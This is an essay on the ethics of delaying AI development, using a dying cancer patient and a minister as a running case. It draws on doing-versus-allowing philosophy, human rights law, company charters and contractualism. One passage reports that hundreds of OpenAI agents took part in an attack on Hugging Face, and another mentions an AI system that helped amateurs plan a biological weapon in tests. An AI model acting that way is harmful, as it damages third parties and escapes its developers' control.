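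Matthew Barnett expects faster AI to bring prosperity to billions of people and thinks a slowdown would hurt them. Kriebitz and colleagues use human rights law in a way that gives some support to part of this view. They argue that societies that adopt AI early may gain a lasting advantage, and that trade restrictions or laws that shut countries out of AI can obstruct human rights. They also ask whether some models will become so basic that denying people access would violate their rights, though they are wary of creating new rights. But their concern is exclusion, and a rule that slowed every country equally would not exclude anyone in particular.

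IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice think the present course of AI development is already hurting poorer countries. They argue that relying on foreign AI weakens a country's own ability to learn and innovate, while data centres take scarce water and energy from local people. They also criticise a "no-brakes approach" to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. They ask for regulation and shared ownership, which is not the same as asking for a slower pace. Still, if they are right about dependence, extra time could help a country that used it to train engineers, build computing centres and write its own rules.

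Poorer countries would gain that time only if the slowdown held back the leaders more than everyone else. Slowing only the few most capable models could do this, because other countries could keep improving their own systems until they approached the same level. Export controls on advanced chips would do the opposite, since they restrict the countries that are behind. Hung and colleagues warn that measures meant to stop dangerous transfers can also block the ordinary cooperation that science depends on. The South Centre fears that dominant companies will shape the rules in their own favour. If those companies designed the slowdown, it might protect their lead, for instance by requiring safety tests that only the largest developers could afford.

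Safety is also shared unequally. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, countries with few hospitals would suffer badly and, judging by the vaccine figures, would probably again be among the last to receive protection. People there have less reason than people in rich countries to accept that danger for early cures, because they are likely to get the cures late. But they also have the most to lose from a slowdown that keeps them poor. Their governments should have a say in whether to slow AI, but the companies and governments best placed to slow the strongest models are mostly in the United States and China.

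## Whether a restriction blocks help or fails to give it

Whether or not the system is dangerous, the minister can say that he has taken nothing from the patient. She has the same cancer and the same doctors as before, and the gains of AI will still arrive, a year later than they might have. On this positive reading, the right to science requires the state to supply benefits, and the minister is supplying them late, as governments often do.

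The patient, by contrast, reads the right as a negative one, which forbids the state to stop somebody who is willing to help another person. The company wants to sell its system, scientists want to use it, and she wants whatever they discover, so she isn't asking the minister for anything. The Committee accepts that the right has both a positive and a negative side, so rereading Article 15 will not show whether the patient or the minister has described the delay correctly. Philosophers have written a good deal about people who stop a rescue without having caused the danger, and their examples are more useful here.

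### The man on his way to market

Michael Huemer (2010), in *Is There a Right to Immigrate?*, imagines a starving man named Marvin who sets out to buy bread at a market where traders would gladly deal with him. Another man, Sam, stops him on the road by force, and Marvin goes home and dies. Huemer thinks that Sam killed Marvin, and that it was murder if Sam could reasonably have foreseen the death. If Sam had only refused to give Marvin food, he would have let Marvin die.

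Huemer was arguing against immigration restrictions, with Sam standing for the US government, and he answered two objections that the minister could also raise. The first objection is that the government did not cause the immigrants' hardship. Huemer replies that Sam didn't cause Marvin's hunger either, since thieves or a failed harvest did, but a person can do harm by stopping someone from escaping a danger that the person didn't cause. So the minister cannot clear himself just by saying that the cancer killed her. The second objection is that a government that keeps its goods to itself merely fails to give a benefit. Huemer answers that the government also stops other people from trading. The same answer applies to the minister, because the AI system belongs to the company.

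Some reasons for interfering are plainly too weak. In one of Huemer's variations, Sam stops Marvin because Sam's daughter wants the same cheap bread and might otherwise have to pay a little more. In another example, a man physically keeps his only rival from reaching a job interview. A government that kept diagnostic software out of hospitals to protect radiologists' salaries would have a similarly weak reason.

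But Huemer deliberately made Marvin's case easy. The bread exists, Marvin's plan would have worked, and nobody comes to serious harm if he eats. Huemer calls Sam's act a *prima facie* violation of Marvin's rights, meaning that it is wrong unless special circumstances excuse it. He accepts that preventing a million deaths would be such a circumstance. Andreessen's word "murder" applies to a government's restriction only to the extent that the restriction resembles what Sam did.

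### Whose net it is

In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), the philosopher Jeff McMahan considers people who remove help that they themselves have given. Woollard (2012) retells his main example in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. Someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has put a net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to another building, where two people are about to fall, McMahan thinks the firefighter merely lets the jumper die, even though the jumper loses the same net and dies in both cases.

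The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* lists three factors that McMahan uses to explain the difference: whether the person who removes the aid also provided it, whether the aid needs anything more from that person, and whether it has begun to work. Removing aid counts as letting someone die only if whoever removes it provided it, and it either still needs that person's support or is not yet working. For example, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of his income to save people in a remote village. He phones to stop the payment, and people die who would have lived. He seems only to have failed to help them, because the money was his and had not yet reached them.

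The enemy's malice might be distorting this judgement, so Woollard considers a man who removes the net to save his wife from another fire. She thinks he permissibly lets the falling man die if the net is his own, but does harm if it belongs to the falling man. She admits that many people would call it murder if he removed his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat.

In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that McMahan has built a moral judgement into his definition, because resources that "properly belong" to someone are resources he may rightfully use. McMahan then seems to classify the removal as letting die because it is permissible, so he cannot use that classification to explain why it is permissible. On Persson and Savulescu's own account, whoever disconnects a working life-support machine causes the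 patient's death, no matter who owns the machine. They don't conclude that doctors must never disconnect one, because they doubt that killing is in itself worse than letting die. McMahan had doubts too, and ended his article by asking whether the way someone acts on one occasion could really matter more than a whole human life.

The circularity is a problem for the minister, who would like to argue that the law puts him in charge of AI releases, so his delay is only a decision about when to provide something. Legal power isn't enough to show this, since Sam would still have been to blame if he had joined the police. A doctor who switches off a respirator with the hospital's approval acts for the people who supply it, but the minister doesn't act for the company, which wants to go ahead with the release. His authority to stop the release has to come from a good reason for stopping it, such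 as the danger to other people, so he can't use that authority to avoid giving the reason.

Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is neither killing nor letting die. He thinks it infringes a negative right, as killing does, but is no worse than letting die when other things are equal. If he is right, the patient could prove that the delay breaches a negative duty without showing that it is gravely wrong. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanser thinks other things are not equal when the victim needs something that the person blocking it doesn't own, and the minister does not own the company's system.

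Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also put removing a barrier to harm in a separate category. They think a person must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid removing a barrier, and more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely letting harm happen. This ranking seems the most sensible of the proposals because it makes the minister's interference serious, but less serious than poisoning someone. Experiments by Barry and two colleagues suggest that ordinary people also distinguish such cases from both doing harm and letting it happen, although this isn't evidence that they are right to do so.

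### Four restrictions on medical AI

The examples suggest three questions: whose help is the government stopping, is that help under way, and does the government have any authority over it beyond the power to forbid it? The answers differ for four things a government might do.

| What the government does | Whose help it is | Whether it is under way | Authority over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders hospitals to switch off AI that reads mammograms | The hospitals' and the maker's | Yes | Power to forbid |
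| Refuses to license a finished diagnostic system | The maker's | Not yet, but it is ready | Power to forbid |
| Halts research that might lead to such a system | The researchers' | No, and it may never exist | Power to forbid |
| Declines to fund that research | The government's own | No | Control of its own money |

Switching off the mammogram software is the case most like taking the net from under a falling man. A woman whose tumour it would have found next week loses protection she already had. Ownership still makes some difference. If a public hospital gives up software it pays for in order to buy dialysis machines, McMahan would probably compare it to the firefighter who moves his net to save others, because the software needs money and staff to keep running. A regulator who orders a private hospital to switch the software off has no such excuse. The women lose the same protection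 in both cases, and those who relied on the public hospital may feel just as badly treated.

Refusing a licence is almost as serious. The system is not yet protecting anyone, but under McMahan's rule this fact excuses only someone who provided the aid. Marvin, similarly, had not yet bought his bread when he was blocked from reaching the market. The philosopher Frances Kamm gives two reasons why letting someone die can be more acceptable than killing: the victim loses only what the agent's own help would have given him, and saving him would mean interfering with the agent. Neither applies to a minister who refuses a licence, because the patient loses the maker's help, and nobody would have to interfere with the minister for the patient to receive it.

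Flanigan's argument against drug approval is about refusals of this kind. In Cato Unbound she points out that officials let people do dangerous things like climbing cliffs without ropes and working as commercial fishermen. Her comparison works well for a patient who wants to try unproven software on herself. The regulator can still say that nobody knows whether the software works, which Sam could not say about bread. But a patient may decide to take that chance.

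Halting research is different because the help does not exist yet. Imagine that Sam stops a farmer from sowing a field whose crop might feed Marvin. Sam has certainly interfered with the farmer, but it is less clear that he has prevented Marvin's rescue, since the crop might fail, ripen after Marvin has died, or go to somebody else. Hanser says that people can prevent a rescue only if it was actually coming.

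Suppose, with made-up figures, that the research has a 20% chance of producing a treatment, that the treatment would then have a 25% chance of coming in time for a particular patient, and that if it did, she would have a 40% chance of getting it. The halt deprives her of a 2% chance of being saved (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4). Any patient would want that chance, and a government should not take it from her for a trivial reason, but Sam took a near-certainty from Marvin. The researchers have a more direct complaint, because the government is stopping them from doing their own work.

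Halting research may still cause more deaths than withdrawing software, since a small reduction in each patient's chance of survival can add up across a great many patients. But the charge of interference is about what the government did to each patient.

If the government declines to pay for research, it blocks nobody, and the researchers can look for money elsewhere. Even cancelling a grant halfway through would resemble the telephone call to the accountant, unless the government had promised the money. In these cases the patient has to rely on the positive reading, but her complaint could still succeed. McMahan, Persson and Savulescu agree that a mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die rather than kills it, yet this is still a terrible wrong because she had a duty to feed it. Similarly, a state that owed patients research money would wrong them by keeping it. But the patient would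 first have to prove that the state owed the money, and she doesn't have to prove this when a regulator stops a willing supplier.

The one-year delay in the invented case is hard to classify because the system is both a product and a research tool. The company has finished it and wants to sell it, so the patient calls the delay a refused licence. The minister calls it a pause in research. His description fits her case better, because she needs a drug that nobody has found, and the system could only help people look for it. But a doctor who wanted to use the same system now to read scans could fairly say that the minister was blocking help that already exists.

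### The ambulance and the crowd

In all four comparisons, the help endangered at most the person who received it. Suppose instead that an ambulance is carrying five dying patients, and the only road to the hospital runs through a crowd. The driver intends to keep going, but a police officer stops the ambulance, and all five die.

Hardly anyone would say that the officer killed the patients. But by the three factors, she looks as bad as the enemy with the net, because she did not provide the ambulance, the rescue was under way, and she had no claim to the vehicle. The factors don't account for whether the rescuer was permitted to save people in that way.

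Kamm has a similar case. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town, and she will be too late unless she drives over someone in the road. Kamm thinks she must not do it. Warren Quinn argued that saving more people isn't enough to justify killing one. If others could kill a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body. It would seem to belong to the community, to be used wherever it did the most good. The ambulance patients therefore had no claim to be driven through the crowd, just as Foot's five patients had no claim to the gas.

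Even so, saying that a third party may intervene is a further step. Suppose only one person is in the road, and running him over would save five people. The driver would still do wrong by running him over. Philosophers call a wrong act with the best outcome an optimific wrong. Mogensen (2015), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, finds a plausible argument that other people may let such an act happen. He says that anyone who rejects the argument has to believe there is a reason to prevent wrong acts besides protecting their victims, and he thinks that belief is a mistake.

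Some writers go further and hold that it is wrong to stop an optimific wrong, meaning a wrong that produces the best outcome. If they are right, the patient could accept that the company would be wrong to release a dangerous system and still object when the minister stops it. Ferzan (2018) disagrees in *The Means Principle and Optimific Wrongs*. She considers a man asleep on tram tracks whose body will stop a runaway tram before it kills five people. The five are not entitled to use him as a shield, so he may get up, and anyone else may wake him or move him. *Preventing optimific wrongings* (2016), a reply to Mogensen, takes a middle position, holding that people do not in general do wrong by failing to intervene, but that in key cases the better outcome may not be their reason for standing aside.

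Ferzan's answer is the most convincing. A right not to be run over would be worth little if nobody could enforce it when enough people stood to gain from its violation. The case for intervening is even stronger when the bystander is a government and the person in the road is a citizen it has a duty to protect.

The disagreement matters only if releasing the AI system would save more people than it killed. On the made-up figures used earlier, the ambulance would kill ten people for every one it saved, so even someone who cared only about how many people lived would stop it.

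A danger justifies stopping only the help that creates it. Software that reads mammograms doesn't endanger the public, so a government restricting the most powerful general AI systems would have little safety reason to switch it off too. The charge of interfering with help is therefore hardest to answer when a government withdraws a safe medical tool already in use.

The danger can also justify halting research, but only research that could itself produce a dangerous system. It would not justify halting work on narrow software for reading scans, even if a single rule for all AI might be convenient.

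### When nobody can see round the bend

The officer could see the crowd, but the minister has only test results and expert opinion. He is more like an officer who stops an ambulance before a blind bend without knowing whether anyone is in the road beyond it.

The mere possibility of harm cannot be enough to stop a rescue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything a person does may eventually cause unforeseeable harm. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, people seem to have a reason to do as little as possible, which is absurd. Charlotte Unruh's reply depends on whether the behaviour changes anyone's *ex ante* risk, the risk a person faces before the outcome is known.

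Her idea helps to separate two kinds of worry about AI. Any new cancer drug might start a chain of events that ends in disaster, but nobody has grounds for thinking that the drug makes disaster more likely. An AI system that has helped amateurs plan a biological weapon in tests, however, foreseeably raises other people's risk. The minister can point to those tests to justify a restriction, but a general feeling that powerful technology ends badly would not justify blocking help.

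If the evidence shows a risk that the company has no right to impose on other people, the patient is in the same position as the people in the ambulance facing a visible crowd. She has no claim to a release that carries that risk, even though the disaster might never have happened. If the risk is low enough for the company to go ahead, a minister who stops it anyway is much closer to Sam.

In the invented case, nobody yet knows which of these is true. An officer at a blind bend may reasonably hold the ambulance while she goes to look. She may not hold it without looking, or keep holding it once she finds the road empty. If the outside experts finish their work in four months and find that the system is safe, the minister has no safety reason to keep the restriction for the other eight, and from then on he would be blocking the company's help.

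So when an AI system is only probably dangerous, a government accused of interference must still give reasons for restricting it. Huemer holds that when coercion does serious harm, its justification must be "correspondingly clear and powerful". When the danger is uncertain, the government can't prove that disaster would have followed, but its justification can still be clear if outsiders can check the tests and see why it thought a delay would help. The government also needs a stronger justification for delaying a diagnostic system that would start saving people tomorrow than for delaying a system that might someday help someone discover a drug.

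Suppose the experts need the full year and find the system safe, but the patient has died. If the minister had good evidence when he ordered the delay, he did not wrong her, just as the officer did no wrong by checking an empty road. But he may have taken away a chance of living from her, and he did it for the sake of other people. As in Thomson's pie case, the government would still owe her family an honest account of what it feared and what it found. If the experts instead found that the system would have helped somebody start an epidemic, her family might still grieve over the delay, but they could not say that the minister had kept her from help she was entitled to.

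## Who would owe the duty to deliver AI's benefits

If the minister lifted the restriction, someone would still have to find a drug for the patient, test it, make it and pay for it. On the positive reading of the right to science, the patient has a claim to this work, so she has to say who owes it to her.

### Rights with nobody on the other side

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that many supposed rights to goods and services are incomplete until an institution assigns the duty to provide them. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), she contrasts them with rights such as the right not to be tortured. Everyone has a duty not to torture, so when an official tortures a prisoner, it is clear who did wrong, even in a country without working courts. But no single person can feed all the hungry, so people have to divide that duty, and until some institution divides it, a hungry woman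 cannot tell who has wronged her.

In *Global justice*, O'Neill (2004) adds that whoever has the duty must be able to carry it out, and that states or "the international community" may lack the power to do so. This is a serious problem for a patient who needs an undiscovered drug, because nobody can guarantee its discovery. At most, someone could have a duty to look for it.

Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, had noticed the same gap but criticized it less harshly. Declarations of human rights list goods, such as education and technical training, that are too scarce in many places for anyone to have a duty to supply them to everyone. Feinberg was still willing to call these needs rights in a "manifesto sense". A person in need, he wrote, has a kind of claim "against the world, even if against no one in particular". He thought such claims might hold only against people who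 do not exist yet. For example, the scientist who could cure a patient's cancer may not have been born. For Feinberg, a manifesto right should guide what governments aim at, but it does not yet put anyone under a duty.

He also described a weaker kind of claim that entitles a person only to a fair hearing, like a plaintiff's case that is good enough to go to trial but may still lose. The patient surely has such a claim against the minister, even if she cannot name anyone who owes her a drug.

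### Can a right come before its duties?

Joseph Raz reverses O'Neill's order in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold someone else to be under a duty. Because the duties follow from the interest, someone can know that every child has a right to education without knowing whether the parents, the town or the national government must provide it. John Tasioulas has defended a similar view against O'Neill, arguing that a right can exist before anyone has settled who bears the duties or exactly what they are.

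This answer works well for education, because plenty of people are able to teach. It works less well for the patient. Her interest in staying alive could hardly be greater, but it can be a sufficient reason for a duty only if somebody could act on it without an unreasonable burden. Tasioulas accepts limits of this sort. A claim that society make a serious effort to treat cancer plausibly meets this condition, but a claim that it find one particular drug, with one particular AI system, within the year does not.

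Henry Shue replies that O'Neill draws too sharp a line between the two kinds of right. In *Basic Rights* (1980) he argued that every basic right involves three layers of duty: to avoid depriving people of something, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to help those who have been deprived anyway. Even the right not to be assaulted depends on police for protection. O'Neill can rightly answer that an attacker does wrong whether or not there are police, but this also shows that the duties in one layer of a right can be assigned while those in another are not.

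Shue later argued that where no institutions exist to divide the work, people share a duty to set them up. On this view, if no one has been assigned a duty, that is a reason to assign it. This would do little for a woman with a year to live, who would probably die before a new research fund made its first grant.

### What the Covenant asks of each state

The Covenant places the duty on states. Article 2 commits each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources", individually and through international assistance. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights calls developing science a "common task" to which every state should contribute on this basis. A state that fails to meet a core obligation must show that it made every reasonable effort to do so.

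A government must also pay for food, schools and hospitals, so "maximum" does not require it to spend everything it has on laboratories, but it cannot claim poverty without evidence. O'Neill still objected. In her 2005 article "The Dark Side of Human Rights", she argued that if a treaty creates the duties, it also creates the matching rights, and those rights hold only against states that joined.

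A developer's home state has the most control over its AI system, but the United States, home to leading AI companies, never ratified the Covenant and is not bound by it. China did ratify it, so it must take the steps that Article 2 requires. It can choose its methods, however, so a patient cannot insist that it rely on any one company's system.

A patient's own state has the clearest legal duty to her, but it often has the least power to help. Suppose a poor country has 20 million people and spends $40 a year on each person's health, or $800 million in all. It could not pay for a leading AI system out of that budget, and it cannot order a foreign company to release one. It could still train doctors to use new tools and approve tested products quickly. But because its duty depends on its available resources, patients in the poorest countries can demand the least from their own governments.

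Assigning the duty to all states jointly would correct this if they could act together, but they have no common treasury or laboratory. Suppose 100 states could fund the search for the drug for $10 billion, or $100 million each. If ninety refuse to pay, do the other ten owe $1 billion each? The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody has to do more than their fair share when others fail to do theirs. Peter Singer's principle that people should prevent great harm when they can do so with only a modest sacrifice suggests that the ten may owe more. On either view, the patient could complain about a state that had not paid its share, but only once there was an agreement on what the shares were.

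An individual researcher might do more for a patient than any minister could, but is also the hardest to hold to a duty. The Committee says that freedom of research includes the right to choose the aims of one's work and to leave a project for reasons of conscience. Jacob Coxon used that freedom when he resigned from Anthropic. If researchers owed patients their labour, his resignation would have wronged people with cancer, which is hard to believe. The duty to support research that John Harris proposes is more plausible because people can meet it in many ways, such as paying taxes or joining a trial. But because people have that choice, no patient can insist that a particular engineer meet the duty by building AI.

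### The company

Companies are not parties to the Covenant. The main international standard for them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm they are involved in. The Guiding Principles create no new legal obligations and do not require a company to invent anything. A company that gave up an unprofitable search for a malaria drug would not breach them merely by stopping.

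According to the official commentary, a company may support human rights through good works, but these do not offset a failure to respect rights in its own operations. A developer therefore could not excuse a reckless release by citing the diseases it hoped to cure. This is close to Foot's view of the hospital gas, although the rule covers the conduct of companies and not how governments should weigh a delay.

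### Promises to benefit humanity

A company with no duty to provide a cure could take one on by promising to provide it. OpenAI's Charter (2018) states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the interests of the people it serves ahead of its own. The Charter also commits OpenAI to using whatever influence it has to ensure that artificial general intelligence "is used for the benefit of all". It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

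In Feinberg's example, a life insurer makes its promise to the man who buys the policy, but his wife can claim the money after his death because the policy names her. The policy also states what she will get. The patient would like a similar claim, but "humanity" does not name her, and neither company's statement specifies what she would receive or when. Under its Charter, OpenAI could even fulfil its mission without delivering anything itself, if its work helps others to succeed.

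OpenAI's statements also contain no promise of speed. The Charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. A patient who relies on the promise of benefits in these statements cannot ignore the passages that allow for delay.

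American company law gives the patient even less. Both companies are public benefit corporations, businesses that must pursue a stated public good as well as profit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that public good and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. But this requirement gives directors no duty to the people who stand to benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

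Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) reports a ruling that directors of public benefit corporations do not have to seek the best price for shareholders when they sell control. The ruling gives directors more freedom to consider the public without giving the public a claim against them.

Anthropic accepts that the legal form alone was not enough, and created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis points out that the trust cannot make the directors' everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of them. The trustees could press Anthropic to consider patients' interests, but patients have no power to instruct the trustees.

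OpenAI has more definite obligations because it began as a charity. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. One requires the company to adopt the Charter as its guiding principles. Another requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, and its chair testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. OpenAI owes these duties and public officials can enforce them, but they are most specific about safety. None of the concessions the group describes entitles patients to a drug or an early release.

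No court has decided whether OpenAI has kept to its mission. Elon Musk sued the company for abandoning it, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the claim itself (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The mission has also changed. The Fletcher School at Tufts University compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that its mission for 2022 was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make a financial return. The later version omits "safely" and the passage about money. OpenAI changed this promise to humanity without consulting humanity, though ordinarily only the person who receives a promise can release the promiser from it.

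These statements still carry some moral weight. OpenAI and Anthropic used them to win the trust of employees, donors and the public, and it would be wrong to accept that trust and then ignore the purpose they stated. They seem to owe the public an honest effort to pursue it, which is a much weaker duty than owing any one patient a cure. That effort would include considering sick people when they decide what to build and how to share the gains.

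The company in the invented case went further by promising that its system would speed up the search for new drugs. If it had no good grounds for that promise, it misled her, and she can complain to the company. But even a firm promise would not bind the minister. Similarly, a builder who promises a family a house by June still has to pass the fire inspection, and if that takes until July, the family should take up the missed date with the builder.

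### Blocking and endangering

So several agents owe the patient some effort, but it is hard to find anyone who owes her the drug. She may still have a complaint against the minister, because a negative duty not to block help binds everyone at once, with no need for an institution to divide it. Sam wronged Marvin by keeping him from the market, even if nobody owed Marvin any bread. O'Neill's objection is to positive rights, so it does not defeat this complaint. The danger to other people may answer it, as with the ambulance and the crowd.

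This means that the patient would have a much weaker complaint if the company itself shelved the system for a year because another product was more profitable. Some people will find that odd, since she would lose the same chance of a cure. But her complaint against the minister is that he restricts a company that is willing to help her. If she won, the company would be free to help, but it could still choose to build better office software instead.

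The minister also takes on a positive duty by intervening. Because he ordered a year of outside study, he must find the experts and the money to finish it on time, and nobody else has to agree to do part of that work.

Safety duties divide in much the same way. The duty not to endanger people falls on whoever builds or runs a dangerous system. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in its attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Once it knew, it was clear that OpenAI should have contained them.

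It is less clear who must protect people from AI built in other countries. A system built in California may endanger a woman in Nairobi, but her government cannot inspect the laboratory. Even without the Covenant, the American government has some duty to people abroad, because customary international law forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice applied that rule to sea mines in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Under the rule, it is clearer whom she could blame for harm from AI than for the lack of a cure. But the rule mainly requires reasonable care, and no one has the job of protecting her if the American government fails to take it.

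Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* reports that OpenAI's leaders have called for an international body to coordinate the most advanced AI work and slow it where necessary. Until governments create such a body, a right to protection from every dangerous AI system in the world is largely a manifesto right, like the right to a cure. The minister should therefore justify the delay by the danger from this company's system, which he has the power to control. A general duty to save the world from AI is a weaker justification, because a foreign rival could release a similar system while his experts were still at work.

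## Whether people nobody can identify hold claims

The woman in the invented case can complain to the minister in person. Most of the people his decision might save or kill cannot, because nobody knows who they are. When a policy will probably save or end lives in a large group, but nobody can say whose, economists call them statistical lives.

The patient would easily win if only identifiable people held claims, since she would be almost the only claimant. But if people nobody can identify also hold claims, the minister has to answer to a great many people on both sides.

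### Why a known victim gets more help

In August 2010 a mine in Chile collapsed and trapped 33 men. The government spent ten to twenty million dollars rescuing them, although the same money could probably have saved more miners if Chile had spent it earlier on mine safety. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) calls this the identified lives effect. People are more inclined to help those they know to be in great danger than unidentified people who face similar harm, so societies tend to pay for treatment before prevention.

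Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four possible causes, including the vividness of a known victim's story. Their experiments strongly supported only one, that people like to save a large share of a group. Rescuing a man trapped underground saves the whole of a group of one, while a safety rule saves a few workers among thousands. The effect is also smaller than its fame suggests, since Lee and Feeley pooled the published experiments in 2016 and found that it was slight on average.

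The share of a group that a drug would save doesn't affect the strength of a patient's claim, because that share depends on how the group is defined. A drug for a rare cancer might save half the people with that cancer but only a tiny fraction of all cancer patients, and each person it saved would gain just as much under either description.

### Chances or outcomes

The philosopher Johann Frick thinks there is a better reason to favour people like the trapped miners. He works within contractualism, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is right if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare the strongest individual complaint against each option, without adding complaints together, and choose the option where that complaint is weakest. In Scanlon's example, a worker is suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter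 room, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. They must free him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

A person's complaint is harder to identify when nobody knows how things will turn out. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

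Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges complaints ex ante, by each person's chances beforehand. He would use the vaccine that carries a risk of death rather than the one that paralyses a leg, because any parent who cared only about her own child would choose it. Contractualists who judge complaints ex post, by what finally happens to people, would use the vaccine that paralyses, because with the other some child will almost certainly die, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally judged complaints ex post but later changed his mind and credited Frick.

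*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma about which objections contractualism should allow. If people may object because of what actually happens to them, a government can hardly justify any large policy, since even a good road will lead to someone's death. If they may object only to their risk of harm, contractualism starts to look like the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to replace.

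Frick's answer to the vaccine case seems right, but it depends on every child having the same interest. The AI delay may be good for a healthy child and bad for the patient. In another of Frick's examples, where interests do conflict, a trapped miner will die unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save about two lives. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because his complaint against certain death is stronger than any other miner's complaint against an extra 2-percentage-point risk of dying.

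Rüger replies that when a miner later dies, one person bears the whole loss, whereas nobody suffers the combined annoyance of a million football fans. If there were 1,000 other miners, about twenty of them would die if the employer saved Jones, and Frick himself thinks that at some number like this the employer should let Jones die. He admits that contractualism cannot explain this without adding a principle that counts the total loss of life.

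### What a name adds

Even if Frick is right about the miners, Jones's advantage comes from the size of his risk, and he would have the same advantage if the rescuers knew only that somebody was down there. Rüger tests the point with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is thin. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the thin box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would leave those hostages with minor but permanent scars. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the thin box, a contractualist saves her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of death, and on Rüger's figures each has better prospects if the villain shoots at the thin box. On Frick's view, someone is then left to die to spare the others scars, merely because nobody can see who it is.

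Rüger is right to reject this result. If not knowing who people are weakened their claims, a minister could reduce what he owed to patients by choosing not to identify them.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would count some unidentified people's complaints in full. In one of his cases, a government has only two ways to avert a disaster. One will make Bob Johnson lose a leg, and the other will release dust that kills the one Californian with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that Californian is, but the person already exists and is certain to die if the dust is released, so Steuwer thinks Bob should lose his leg. If a roulette wheel will instead pick the victim from 40 million people, he thinks Bob should keep his leg, because until the wheel stops, every Californian has an excellent chance of surviving. Steuwer calls the person with the predisposition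 "doomed" and the wheel's victim "luckless".

Some cancer patients may be doomed in this sense, because their tumours' mutations already determine which drugs could work. But whether researchers find such a drug in time depends on many events that have not happened yet. It is uncertain whether human extinction will happen, but its victims would include everyone alive at the time, so nobody needs a wheel or a genetic test to identify them.

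Caspar Hare raises a further puzzle in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012). Many wrongs have an obvious victim, such as someone fed contaminated meat. But when chance would have determined the victim, there may be no fact about whom a different decision would have harmed. If the minister orders the delay and no epidemic follows, perhaps nobody could ever say whose life he saved, or which patients an earlier drug would have reached. The best reply is that everyone he put at risk was a definite person with a claim that he take the risk to them seriously.

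### The ill, the healthy and the unconceived

People who are already ill have the clearest complaint against a delay, because they exist now and waiting lowers their chance of living. This applies equally to the thousands of patients a minister will never meet and to one who visits his office.

A man who is healthy now but will develop cancer in three years can also lose from the delay. Ex ante, his complaint is weak, because he has only a small chance of needing the drug during the delay and he gains some safety in return. Ex post, if he dies because the drug came a year late, his loss is as great as anyone's. The minister can tell his family that the delay was in his interest as far as anyone could then judge. If true, that is a good answer, but the minister can't give it to someone who was already dying when the delay began.

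Whether people not yet conceived hold claims is harder to say because of what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so a small change in when parents conceive produces a different child. A major AI policy would change where people work and whom they meet, and after a few decades most newborns could be different people from those who would have been born without it. Suppose a girl born in 2050, after a delay in AI development, dies of a disease that faster AI would have cured. Without the delay, her parents would probably never have conceived her. If her life was worth living, the delay did not leave her worse off.

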